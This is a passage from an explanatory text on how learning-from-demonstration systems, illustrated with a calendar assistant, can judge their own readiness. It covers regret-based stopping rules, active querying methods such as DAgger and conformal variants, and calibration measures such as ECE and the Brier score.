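The rule now contains two different 95% figures. The first is how sure the robot is about the user's values, which only more demonstrations can improve. The second accounts for random error from sampling, and more computing improves it. The correction also assumes that the samples are independent. Successive samples from a Markov chain tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them provide somewhat less information than 1,000 independent samples would.

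### How well the rule worked

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments. Two had a limited number of distinct situations: a grid with a goal square, and a road with traffic. The other two were continuous: landing a spacecraft, and guiding a robot around a pit of lava. The simulated teacher always acted optimally, in situations drawn at random. Two simpler stopping rules served as rivals:

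- Under the convergence rule, the robot declares itself ready when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations in a row.
- Under the held-out rule, it sets aside every third to seventh demonstration, depending on the setting, and declares itself ready when its policy matches all of those it set aside.

In the grid and driving environments, the regret rule had an F1 score near 1.00 at every limit from 0.1 to 0.5, so it rarely stopped too early or too late. The convergence rule was significantly less accurate. It needed a median of 12% fewer demonstrations in these two environments, but more in the continuous environments.

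The held-out rule was about as accurate as the regret rule, with no significant difference in F1, but it needed many more demonstrations. The assistant can't learn from the cases the rule sets aside, and the rule counts only exact matches as correct. If Tuesday and Wednesday suit the user equally well, an assistant that proposes Tuesday when she proposed Wednesday still fails the check.

The same method can test whether the policy beats an existing one by a given margin. The robot then needs a high-confidence lower bound on the improvement. F1 scores in the grid and driving environments fell from 1.00 for a required improvement of 20% to 0.95 for 60%, because the conservative bound made the robot keep asking for demonstrations when its policy was already good enough. An office assistant could use this version if the user already has simple calendar rules and wants to know whether the assistant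 would do better.

Letting the robot choose which situations to ask about reduced the number of demonstrations by about 13% in the grid and driving environments, with no loss of accuracy. The robot used Brown and colleagues' method to pick the situation where the value-at-risk of regret was highest. In Brown and colleagues' own driving simulator, where they gave the demonstrations by keyboard, the robot asked more about rare situations as the number of initial demonstrations grew. Their original stopping rule was stricter because it required the risk to be low in the worst situation, not only on average. A calendar assistant could ask the user about an invented unusual invitation, since it can't make a real one arrive.

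Trinh and colleagues also made some of the simulated demonstrations suboptimal. The rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the share of premature declarations passed 5% when only about 20% were. The 20% threshold is the better guide when an early declaration does more harm than a late one. People in the study with human participants gave suboptimal demonstrations less often than that.

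Each participant taught the robot in the grid and driving environments under all three rules without knowing which rule was in use. At the end of each round they saw the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they had intended:

| Stopping rule | Grid: share of situations shown | Grid: rating | Driving: share of situations shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
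| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not (p-values between 0.05 and 0.1), so the study doesn't establish that people preferred the resulting policies. The study does provide reasonable evidence that the regret rule saved effort without an obvious loss of quality.

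People also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher at the same regret limit. The simulated teacher used randomly drawn cases, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative ones. An assistant that watches someone work sees invitations in whatever order colleagues send them, so the simulated results are probably closer to its situation.

Earlier bounds require too many demonstrations for such a declaration to be practical. For a regret limit of 0.1, a bound that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and one that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007 requires 3,654,126. At a limit of 0.5, they still require 64,963 and 146,166. Bounds of this type depend on estimates of how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, and accurate estimates take many demonstrations. Brown and Niekum add that these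 bounds must hold for the worst conceivable reward function, which puts all its weight on the one feature where the policy and the demonstrator differ most, even if the demonstrator's choices make such a function very unlikely. The Bayesian rule needs far fewer demonstrations because it disregards unlikely reward functions, so the reliability of its declarations depends on the assumptions used to decide which ones are unlikely.

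### A missing feature and a misjudged user

Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot uses the same features as its teacher. If it doesn't, it can be certain and wrong. Our user moves Friday afternoon meetings unless a client is coming. Suppose the assistant's features are the day, hour, length and sender, but not the list of attendees. Over several months, a colleague in sales sends 20 Friday afternoon invitations. The user moves the 18 internal meetings and accepts the two with clients.

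All 20 look the same to the assistant. With β at 2, it expects a slip in about 12% of close decisions, so two odd acceptances in 20 are unremarkable. Under practically every reward function it samples, she prefers to move Friday afternoon meetings. Its policy of moving them all has about zero regret under each one, whether it looks at the 950th or the 962nd, so it declares itself ready.

Suppose moving an internal meeting is worth one point more to her than accepting it, and accepting a client meeting is worth 15 points more than moving it. On those 20 invitations, the best policy earns 18 + 30 = 48 points, random answers earn 24, and the assistant's policy earns 18. Its true regret is (48 − 18)/(48 − 24) = 1.25, which is worse than answering at random.

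More demonstrations make this worse. Another hundred invitations in the same proportions would make the assistant more certain, because the explanation involving clients was never among the candidates. Sampling more of the candidate explanations doesn't help either, since the set still leaves that one out.

The assistant also needs the right value of β, which Trinh and colleagues fix in advance. In the earlier example, an assistant with β at 2 needed two afternoon acceptances before it declared itself ready. With β at 4, it assumes the user picks the better of two close options 98% of the time, so one acceptance is enough. If she actually does so 88% of the time, there was a 12% chance that she would have accepted that meeting even if she dislikes status meetings. Setting β too high therefore makes the assistant declare itself ready too early, and setting it too low makes it ask unnecessary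 questions.

Trinh and colleagues suggest measuring the demonstrator's reliability before the teaching starts. A calendar assistant could show the user an old invitation again, with all its details, and see whether she gives the same answer. This would also help separate slips from missing features. If she reliably accepts the two client meetings when she sees them again, they weren't slips, and the assistant is missing a feature. But repetition can't expose a consistent mistake. Someone who always accepts her manager's invitations out of guilt and always regrets it will look like someone who values them.

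### A guarantee for imperfect teachers

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves the first guarantee for a learner that chooses its own questions and has a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes. The learner asks about the situation where it expects the answer to reveal the most about whether its policy is seriously wrong.

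The proof has three steps. If no policy yet meets the required standard, there must be some situation in which the learner's choice has an appreciable chance of being seriously wrong. Watching the teacher act there yields at least a certain minimum of information. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't go on gaining that minimum forever, and it must eventually meet the standard. The expected number of questions is at most

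4 × h × A² × (A − 1)³ × S ÷ [δ × (1 − e^(−βm))²]

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, δ the permitted chance of failure and m the loss that counts as serious in a single decision. The initial uncertainty h is at most ln 3 × S × A × (A − 1). For an assistant with 20 kinds of invitation, three possible answers, β = 2, a serious loss of half a point and a 5% permitted chance of failure, the limit is about 38 million questions. In practice the method needs far fewer. On a grid of 100 squares, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited squares met its standard within 50 questions. The theorem therefore guarantees that the questions will end, but doesn't give a useful estimate of how many a user should expect.

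The experiments also showed a flaw in an earlier method, which chooses questions by finding where the teacher's next action is hardest to predict. In one grid, Bajgar and colleagues included a "jail" square that the robot couldn't leave and where every action was equally good. The teacher's actions there were unpredictable but revealed nothing, so a robot using the earlier method asked about that square every time and never learned the task. A calendar assistant using the same method would keep asking about meetings that the user doesn't care about either way.

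Bajgar and colleagues still assume a known β and a learner that knows everything about its environment except the rewards, and they tested only on small grids. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) analyses a setting closer to that of a language model, in which the learner answers a question and then sees a demonstrator's answer, but never its own score. It gives a limit on the learner's regret even if the demonstrator's answers are imperfect, but no rule for deciding when to stop learning.

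Applying Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule to a language-model agent would require a list of features and a way to compute the best policy for each sampled reward function. This is relatively easy for answering invitations, because each answer is independent of the others and the best policy is to give the highest-valued one. But preparing a quarterly report involves hundreds of dependent steps, and nobody can compute the best way to do it under a thousand different sets of values.

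### Testing the task region by region

Sometimes the learner can check its competence without modelling anyone's values. Das, Patankar and colleagues (2024), in *Screw Geometry Meets Bandits*, taught a robot arm to pour and scoop by guiding it through the movements by hand. Their planner adapts a recorded movement to new object positions while preserving its essential constraints, such as keeping a cup upright until it is time to pour. The adapted plan counts as successful if the arm's joints can carry it out, which a computer can check in simulation.

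Das and colleagues therefore define sufficiency as coverage. The demonstrations are sufficient when the robot can produce a successful plan for at least 95% of the possible object positions. They divide the table into K regions and treat these as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Here a machine pays out when planning fails, so the most rewarding machine is the robot's weakest region. The robot tests each region on

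n = (2/ε²) × ln(2K/δ)

random positions, where ε is the permitted error in the estimated failure rate and δ is the permitted chance of a larger error. With 16 regions, ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.05, n is about 32,300. The robot then asks for a demonstration at a failed position in the weakest region and repeats the test. It stops when the estimated failure rate in every region is at most 3%, which leaves a margin of two percentage points below the real limit of 5%.

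Das and colleagues found that two demonstrations were enough for pouring and four for scooping. In 1,000 simulated runs for each choice of K, the robot never needed more than seven demonstrations. The number of regions changed what the result meant. With the whole table as a single region, two demonstrations achieved 95% coverage. When they divided the table into 16 regions and tested the same two demonstrations, they found a corner where planning succeeded only 60% of the time.

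An average can hide the same kind of weak spot in a calendar assistant, so the assistant should base its declaration on a separate figure for each important kind of invitation. But four types of sender, four times of day and three lengths make 48 combinations, and Das and colleagues note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of objects in the task.

The rest of the method is harder to apply to an assistant. The robot can run half a million tests in simulation because a program can check whether each one succeeded. An assistant can generate imaginary invitations just as easily and check whether it has seen similar ones. This coverage check would show where it lacks experience, but only the user knows the right answers, so the assistant would still need them from her to find out how often it is right.

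### Checking the assumptions behind the policy

The missing client feature caused harm because the assistant never questioned its own description of the task. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues proposed that robots should monitor such assumptions continuously. The designer lists the assumptions each part of the software makes, for example that the camera image is up to date, that the robot moves straight when it tries to, and that obstacles stay still. A small program checks each assumption while the robot works. In four simulated mazes, the rate of violations correlated strongly with the time the robot took to finish (coefficients from 0.78 to 0.89).

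Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, developed this into a full method. They added progress checks, such as average speed and the share of the distance covered, and used past runs to turn all the checks into a prediction:

predicted total time = time elapsed + planned remaining time × η

The multiplier η is the time the rest of the task actually took divided by the time planned for it, measured from moments in past runs when the checks gave similar results. Suppose a robot is 60 seconds into a task with a limit of 220 seconds, and the rest is planned to take another 100. Among the similar past moments, those with 70% of the weight have an η of 1.1 and the others have an η of 2. The predicted totals are 170 and 260 seconds, so the probability of finishing in time is 0.7.

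Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real robot arm that arranged nine blocks on a table. Checks on assumptions predicted failure earlier than checks on progress, often near the start of the task, but they were less reliable in conditions that the robot had never encountered. In one test, the researchers damaged a wheel more severely than in any training run, so the robot kept predicting success for a long time even though it detected the violated assumptions. In another, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The check that the world was stationary malfunctioned, and a predictor that used only the assumption checks kept predicting success. Predictors that included progress predicted failure within about 30 to 40 seconds.

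A calendar assistant might usefully check whether the user is in her usual time zone, whether the sender is in the company directory, and whether the user gives the same answer to invitations that look the same. The last check would have flagged the two client meetings. How often she corrects the assistant would be a natural measure of progress, and it could reveal problems that nobody thought to list.

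In one of the navigation tasks, the self-assessment software took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that did the task. Cao and colleagues found that the sensor checks alone gave good predictions for much less effort, though they don't expect those checks to be the best subset for every robot.

The robot's prediction about itself can also be wrong. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich therefore trained another model to assess whether the prediction is reliable. This model uses the probability the robot assigned to its prediction, the distance between the current situation and the most similar past ones, the share of the task completed, and the share of the predicted time already used.

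On the block task, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual results was 24.4% for the robot's original predictions, 2.6% for the added model, and 1.8% for Platt calibration, a standard way of rescaling probabilities. The added model's main strength was recognizing which predictions were wrong. It scored 0.948 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original predictor scored 0.774 on the same scale, but for telling successful runs from failed ones, so the difference between the scores doesn't show an improvement.

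On the block task, the robot's stated probability alone scored only 0.574 at identifying wrong predictions, while the other three inputs together scored 0.941. Two of those three describe how far the task has progressed, so they carry no information before it starts, when an assistant would declare itself ready. The remaining two inputs, stated probability and distance from past experience, scored 0.759 together. An assistant that also reports how closely a new task resembles its demonstrations therefore gives the user useful information beyond its confidence.

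## Asking for help during the task and what the questions reveal

An assistant can also check, for each case, how confident it is and how much the case differs from its past experience. It acts on the cases that pass and asks about the rest, and it should ask less often as it learns from the answers. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask about. The assistant doesn't have to declare itself ready for the whole task at once. This approach also produces a running count of questions, but that count may not be a reliable measure of readiness.

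### Confidence-based autonomy

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, set out such an algorithm for robots. At each decision:

1. The robot finds the most similar situation in its demonstrations and measures the distance to it. It also computes its preferred action and its confidence in that action.
2. If the distance is below one limit and the confidence is above another, it acts.
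3. Otherwise it pauses and asks. It adds the teacher's answer to its demonstrations, retrains, and recomputes both limits.
4. If it acts and the teacher sees a mistake, she shows what it should have done. The robot stores her correction with the situation in which it went wrong.

At the start, the limits make the robot ask about everything. It needs both tests because some statistical models are most confident where they have no data. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, confidence can be highest in the middle.

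The distance limit is three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. To set the confidence limit, the robot holds back some demonstrations, finds the ones its policy gets wrong, and averages its confidence in those wrong answers. If a calendar assistant got three held-back invitations wrong, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its limit would be 0.7, so it would repeat the third mistake without asking for help. Chernova and Veloso note that a stricter rule could use the highest value instead of the average.

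The two researchers tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where a car faster than all the others had to weave through traffic. Every version began with the same 300 demonstrations, and one of the researchers was the only teacher.

| Source of further demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot asked, with one fixed confidence limit | 1,008 | 3.8% |
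| Robot asked, with several adjusted limits | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asked and teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

The two robots that learned only by asking had no questions left, so they were finished by their own standard, but they still hit other cars. In most of these collisions, the robot merged too close to another car and touched its bumper. The robots were confident in those moves, so they never asked about them.

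Corrections fixed this. In the combined version, 83% of all demonstrations came from the car's questions, but 73% of the last 100 came from the teacher's corrections. With corrections alone, the car needed fewer demonstrations but had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask questions. For an assistant that sends answers to real colleagues, the extra questions are probably worth asking.

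The robot must be able to pause while it waits for an answer. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *A Confidence-Based Approach to Multi-Robot Learning from Demonstration*, used those pauses to let one person teach up to seven robots at once. Most invitations can also wait a few hours.

### Learning from situations the user never gets into

The corrections had another advantage, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains mathematically. If an assistant makes mistakes with probability ε in the situations the user meets, its expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can be as high as T²ε, rather than about Tε. This is because the first mistake can take the assistant into situations that no demonstration covers, where it may get every remaining step wrong. There are T chances to make that first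 mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps. For a 20-step task with a 1% error rate, the expected number is up to 4 instead of 0.2.

Invitations are mostly independent, but they share a calendar. If the assistant wrongly accepts two overlapping meetings, both organizers may write to ask whether the user is coming. She never double-books herself, so her record has no example of how to reply.

The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

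1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy do the task and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each one.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

Finally, the method keeps whichever version does best in a validation test. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy's own actions lead to, the policy's extra cost over the expert's is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When she can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But u can be as large as T if a mistake is irreversible, and then the advantage disappears.

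In a kart-racing game, training on more of the human expert's laps did not help the learner stay on the track, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right against obstacles. When each step of a task affects later steps, a long record of the user's own work is therefore weaker evidence that the AI is ready than its size suggests.

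### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time because she has to label every situation. People also label badly when they aren't in control, since a driver whose steering has a delayed effect or none at all tends to change how she steers. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the expert take over completely. She watches the car drive, takes the wheel when it gets into danger, and hands back control once it is safe. The system learns only from the stretches she drives.

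The system also uses her interventions to set a safety threshold. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the system measures uncertainty by how much their outputs disagree. It records this uncertainty each time she takes over, and the threshold is the average of the last quarter of those records. It excludes the earlier ones because they came from less well-trained versions of the policy.

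Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold on a simulated road with stationary cars. The trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from positions where its doubt was below the threshold, and 7.5 when its starting doubt was above the threshold. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre in the first case and 12.1 times in the second. They also tried the method on a real car with simulated obstacles, where it had no collisions and never left the road, but they caution that the test was small.

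A calendar assistant could similarly record its confidence each time the user overrides it and use the average as its threshold. The threshold would then reflect what she objects to, and she wouldn't have to guess a number. But because it is an average, she will have objected to some answers in which the assistant had more confidence. It also reflects only the mistakes she notices. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognize and respond to danger, and a user who learns a week later that the assistant wrongly declined a meeting is in that position.

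### Noticing that the user has changed

The user's habits may change after the assistant has learned them. Estimates of uncertainty that rely on the original demonstrations can then stay low even though the predictions are out of date. ConformalDAgger, which Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adjusts its uncertainty with each new piece of feedback. It puts a range around every predicted action, and the range should contain the expert's real choice a set share of the time, such as 90%. After each step it updates the width:

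new width = old width + (γ/p) × (miss − α) × feedback

"Miss" is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. α is the permitted share of misses, and γ controls the size of the adjustments. "Feedback" is 1 if the expert showed her choice at this step and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of getting feedback. Dividing by p compensates for the steps without feedback. When the range becomes too wide, the robot asks for help.

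Suppose the assistant proposes start times for meetings, with a range of 30 minutes either way, and asks the user whenever the range exceeds 60. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 10 minutes, and suppose the user gives feedback on one proposal in five, so p is 0.2. A hit narrows the range by 5 minutes and a miss widens it by 45. If the user starts taking her children to school and rejects an early slot, the miss widens the range to 75 minutes and the assistant begins to ask. She answers every time, so p is now 1 and each hit narrows the range by only one minute. She has to confirm 15 proposals before the questions stop.

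In the long run, the share of misses approaches α no matter how the expert behaves. This doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a poor one can meet the target with a very wide range. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only in the limit, while real robots work for a finite time.

In a simulation, a robot using ConformalDAgger carried a cup to the expert's preferred spot. When the expert began to prefer a different spot, the robot went from receiving feedback about 20% of the time to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, a rival method that relies on disagreement among several policies, that share stayed near 30%. At the change, the expert's action fell outside ConformalDAgger's range at most 40% of the time and outside EnsembleDAgger's every time. When the expert's preference didn't change, the two methods asked for help about equally often. A real robot arm that had learned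 to wipe a whiteboard in straight strokes also asked for more help when its operator switched to a zigzag.

In these tests, the expert gave feedback about 20% of the time even when the robot hadn't asked. The formula changes the range only in response to feedback, so if the assistant has stopped asking and the user has stopped checking, the assistant can't detect that her habits have changed. For our user, 20% would mean eight checks a month.

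### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Many questions are redundant because the expert has already answered several like them. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, propose a method called CRSAIL that asks only where the learner has little experience:

1. It trains a first policy on the demonstrations and lets it run without asking anything.
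2. For each of the N situations the policy meets, it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest situation that the expert has already labelled.
3. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as its threshold.
4. After every later run, it asks about the situations whose distance is above the threshold, adds the answers and retrains.

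Here α is roughly the share of situations that would prompt a question at the start. Firouzkouhi and colleagues used values from 0.93 to 0.95 in their main comparisons. With 1,000 situations and α at 0.93, the threshold is the 71st smallest distance, so almost all of the situations prompt a question at first. As labelled examples accumulate in the places the learner visits, fewer situations lie beyond the threshold.

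The number of questions falls only because the threshold stays fixed. If the method recalculated the threshold from the latest situations, it would keep marking about the same share of them as unfamiliar. For example, an assistant that always asks about the least familiar tenth of its invitations will ask about four in forty no matter how much it has learned. With a fixed threshold, though, the conformal guarantee holds only in the ideal case, because it assumes that later situations resemble the first ones, and they stop doing so as the policy improves.

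CRSAIL needed 3.4% as many answers as DAgger in a simulated balancing task, 28.3% as many in a pushing task and 36.7% as many in a hopping task. The expert in each task was a trained program. In the hopping task, a rival method, ThriftyDAgger, asked about a quarter fewer questions than CRSAIL. Even the expert usually fell after a few hops in that task, so familiar situations weren't necessarily safe.

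### Learning a task or leaving it to the user

Some tasks aren't worth teaching. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes COIL, which plans for a whole series of upcoming tasks. For each one, the robot can use a skill it has, ask for a lesson, ask about a preference, or leave the job to the person. COIL treats this choice like a company's decision about where to open warehouses. A warehouse takes a lot of money to open but can then serve many customers. Similarly, a lesson takes a lot of effort but can help with every similar task that follows, while leaving a job to the person completes only that job.

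In their simulations, each task carried a penalty of 10 points if the robot did it and 80 if the person did. A preference question added 20 points, and a lesson added 50, 100 or 200, depending on how hard the person found teaching. Suppose a lesson adds 100 points and always works, and one preference answer covers all similar tasks. A single task then totals 130 points if the person teaches the robot and 80 if the person does it, so the person should do it. For two similar tasks, the total is 140 with teaching and 160 by hand. If a lesson adds 200 points, teaching gives a lower total only from the fourth task onwards.

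Over sequences of 15 simulated tasks in which lessons had a high cost, COIL's average cost was 1,158 points, compared with 1,661 for a version of confidence-based autonomy that asked for lessons on every kind of task. When lessons had a low cost, the two methods had the same average cost. COIL also stopped asking for lessons when they failed. A real robot arm couldn't learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface interfered with the camera, so the planner left the mugs to the person. A rival planner kept asking for mug lessons. COIL has to know in advance which tasks are coming, and it assumes that the person's preferences stay the same.

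When lessons carried a high penalty, COIL's robot asked fewer than one question per sequence on average, including requests for both lessons and preferences. But it left 13 of the 15 tasks to the person, so it was hardly ready to take over. A measure of readiness based on questions therefore also has to count the tasks the assistant hands back.

### What a falling question rate proves

A falling question rate is evidence of readiness only if the learner's uncertainty is reliable, because a learner that is confident where it is ignorant also stops asking. In the pushing task studied by Firouzkouhi and colleagues, the number of questions alone was a poor guide to readiness. With α at 0.5, CRSAIL asked an average of 167 questions per run, and 16 of 25 runs reached the expert's level. With α at 0.93, it asked 565, and all 25 runs did. But ThriftyDAgger asked about 1,290 questions in the same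 task, and when it started with the most demonstrations, only one run in five reached the expert's level.

Our user's assistant might ask about all 40 invitations in its first month, but only 6 of the 120 that arrive in months four to six. If later invitations are similar, it can expect to ask about 5% of them, and be 95% certain that the share will be below 10%. It should include these figures when it declares that it is ready, so the user knows how much work she will still have, probably answering two questions a month.

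The count doesn't show whether the assistant answered the other 114 invitations as the user would have. Suppose she also answers 30 of those, chosen at random, without seeing the assistant's answers, and disagrees with it once. The declaration could then read: "I expect to ask you about 2 invitations in 40. Of the answers I give alone, you would probably change about 3 in 100, but it could be as many as 15." The estimate of the question rate is much more precise because it uses every invitation, while the estimate of the error rate uses only the 30 she checked. Her answers to the assistant's questions can't improve the error estimate, because the assistant chose those cases for being difficult or unfamiliar.

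Most of these methods would fail on the 20 Friday afternoon meetings described earlier, and the assistant would move every client meeting without asking. It can't tell the two client meetings from the 18 internal ones, so a test of unfamiliarity never prompts a question. Its confidence in moving the meeting is about 90%, which is above a limit of 0.8, so a confidence test doesn't prompt one either. Nor does a conformal method that allows a 10% miss rate. If the user gives feedback on all 20 meetings, the two misses widen the range by 2 × 0.9 units and the 18 hits narrow it by 18 × 0.1, which leaves its width unchanged.

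The rate of questions can also fall for reasons unrelated to learning. In a quiet month, the user may get no invitations from lawyers or new clients. A count for each kind of invitation would reveal this, as would the share of unfamiliar invitations that prompted a question. The rate can also fall if the assistant treats its own unchecked answers as demonstrations, because each answer it sends then makes the next similar invitation look more familiar. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, in *Learning to Share Autonomy from Repeated Human-Robot Interaction*, warn of a similar loop in robot arms that help disabled people with everyday tasks. An arm that moves towards a cup could take its own movement as a sign that the person wants the cup. Their system therefore infers the task only from the person's commands, and an assistant should likewise learn only from answers the user gave or approved.

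An assistant that is ready may also keep asking about choices that don't matter to the user. Chernova and Veloso found that their basic algorithm would do this because inconsistent demonstrations keep its confidence low. They extended it to learn that more than one action can be acceptable.

Questions can also tell the user what the assistant has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes robots that choose some questions for this purpose, and an online survey found that such questions did show people what the robot had learned. An assistant might ask, "Should I move this meeting, as I do with all your Friday afternoon meetings?" The user would probably reply that it shouldn't move the ones with clients, and the assistant would learn that it needs to consider whether a meeting is with a client. The assistant should count these questions separately from those it asks because it is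 unsure, since it can ask these even when it is confident.

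## Whether stated confidence matches the record of success

The rules for acting, asking and waiting all treat the assistant's confidence as a true probability. An assistant is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence, on 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence, and so on for every figure it reports:

P(right | confidence = p) = p

### Forty invitations grouped by confidence

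Suppose the meeting assistant predicts the user's answer to all forty invitations in a month, and she then answers them herself without seeing the predictions.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. Here it is (10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.05) ÷ 40, or 0.075. Real confidence figures rarely repeat exactly, so researchers usually sort them into ranges. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of ranges can change which method looks best.

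The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it can be calculated without grouping the predictions. A right prediction at 0.90 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The squared differences for the forty predictions add up to 7.6, so the score is 0.19. Lower scores are better, and an assistant that always gave a confidence of 0.50 would score 0.25.

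### Calibration on average and case by case

The assistant was right on 27 of the 40 invitations, or 67.5%. If it had reported a confidence of 0.675 every time, its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been zero. But the same score for every invitation can't help decide which ones to hand back, because any threshold would make the assistant either act on all of them or ask about all of them.

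The Brier score does reflect the difference. Always reporting 0.675 scores 0.219, which is worse than the assistant's 0.19. The assistant's score equals 0.219, plus 0.006 for miscalibration, minus 0.036 for separating easy invitations from hard ones. AUROC measures only the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The assistant scores 0.73, and the constant report scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

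In Lin and colleagues' tests on simulated household tasks, an agent built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. A standard statistical correction reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.65 to below 0.001, but only by replacing nearly every estimate with the average success rate of 11%. The corrected estimates had an AUROC of 0.498, which means they were no better than chance at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

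A group of cases can also look calibrated when the confidence is wrong for every one of them. In the earlier example, the assistant was 90% confident on each of the 20 Friday afternoon invitations and right on 18 of them, so its confidence matched its success rate. But its confidence should have been close to 100% for the 18 internal meetings and close to 0% for the two with clients.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), a study of why agents rewarded for independence overstate their confidence, uses a stricter definition, in which confidence must equal the true probability of success in each individual case. A record can't confirm this directly, because each invitation arrives only once. The nearest practical substitute is a separate figure for each important kind of invitation.

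Errors in confidence can also cancel out over the course of a task. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by looking up information, and asked it at every step how likely its final answer was to be right. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the estimate was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, yet the ECE over all steps was a moderate 0.125. Correcting all the steps together reduced the ECE to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at the end. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent answered more questions correctly (72% against 66%) but was overconfident at every step, and its ECE was 0.248. An assistant that arranges a meeting, books the room and sends the agenda needs a separate check on its confidence just before it sends the agenda, when the user might rely on that confidence most.

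### Why one user's record is too short

Twenty predictions at 90% confidence are weak evidence of whether 90% is the right figure. If it is, the typical random error in the observed success rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20), or about 7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated assistant would get 17 or fewer right about a third of the time. If 17 of the 20 predictions are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 62% to 97%.

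ECE also tends to be too high in small samples because it counts every gap as positive, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. With the group sizes in the table, a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an ECE of about 0.084 on average, so the measured 0.075 is no evidence of miscalibration. Lin and colleagues recommend simulating a calibrated predictor on the same groups to see how much error chance alone would produce. They also recommend reporting the signed gap, which is average confidence minus the success rate, because it needs fewer cases and shows the direction of the error. In the table it is 0.75 − 0.675, so the assistant looks overconfident by 7.5 points, but the typical random error is about 6 points.

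Reducing the random error in the 90% group to 2 points takes 225 predictions. At 20 a month that is more than eleven months.

### Borrowing evidence from other users

The assistant can begin with other people's records and give this user's record more weight as it grows. A simple version is

estimated success rate = (her right predictions + k × success rate for others) ÷ (her predictions + k)

where k is the number of her own predictions that the borrowed evidence is worth. It should be large if users are much alike and small if they differ. Suppose k is 20 and the assistant is right for other users on 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence. Our user's 17 out of 20 then gives an estimate of (17 + 18)/40, or 87.5%.

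Evidence borrowed from other users can make the estimate wrong for an unusual user. If the assistant is right on only 12 of her 20 invitations, the formula gives 75%, which is 15 points too high if its true success rate for her is 60%. After 100 predictions with 60 right, the estimate is still 65%. The error is largest in the first months, when the assistant is most likely to need the borrowed evidence. The average across all users can hide this error. If the assistant is right 92% of the time for 95 users and 52% of the time for five others, a stated confidence of 90% matches the overall record exactly.

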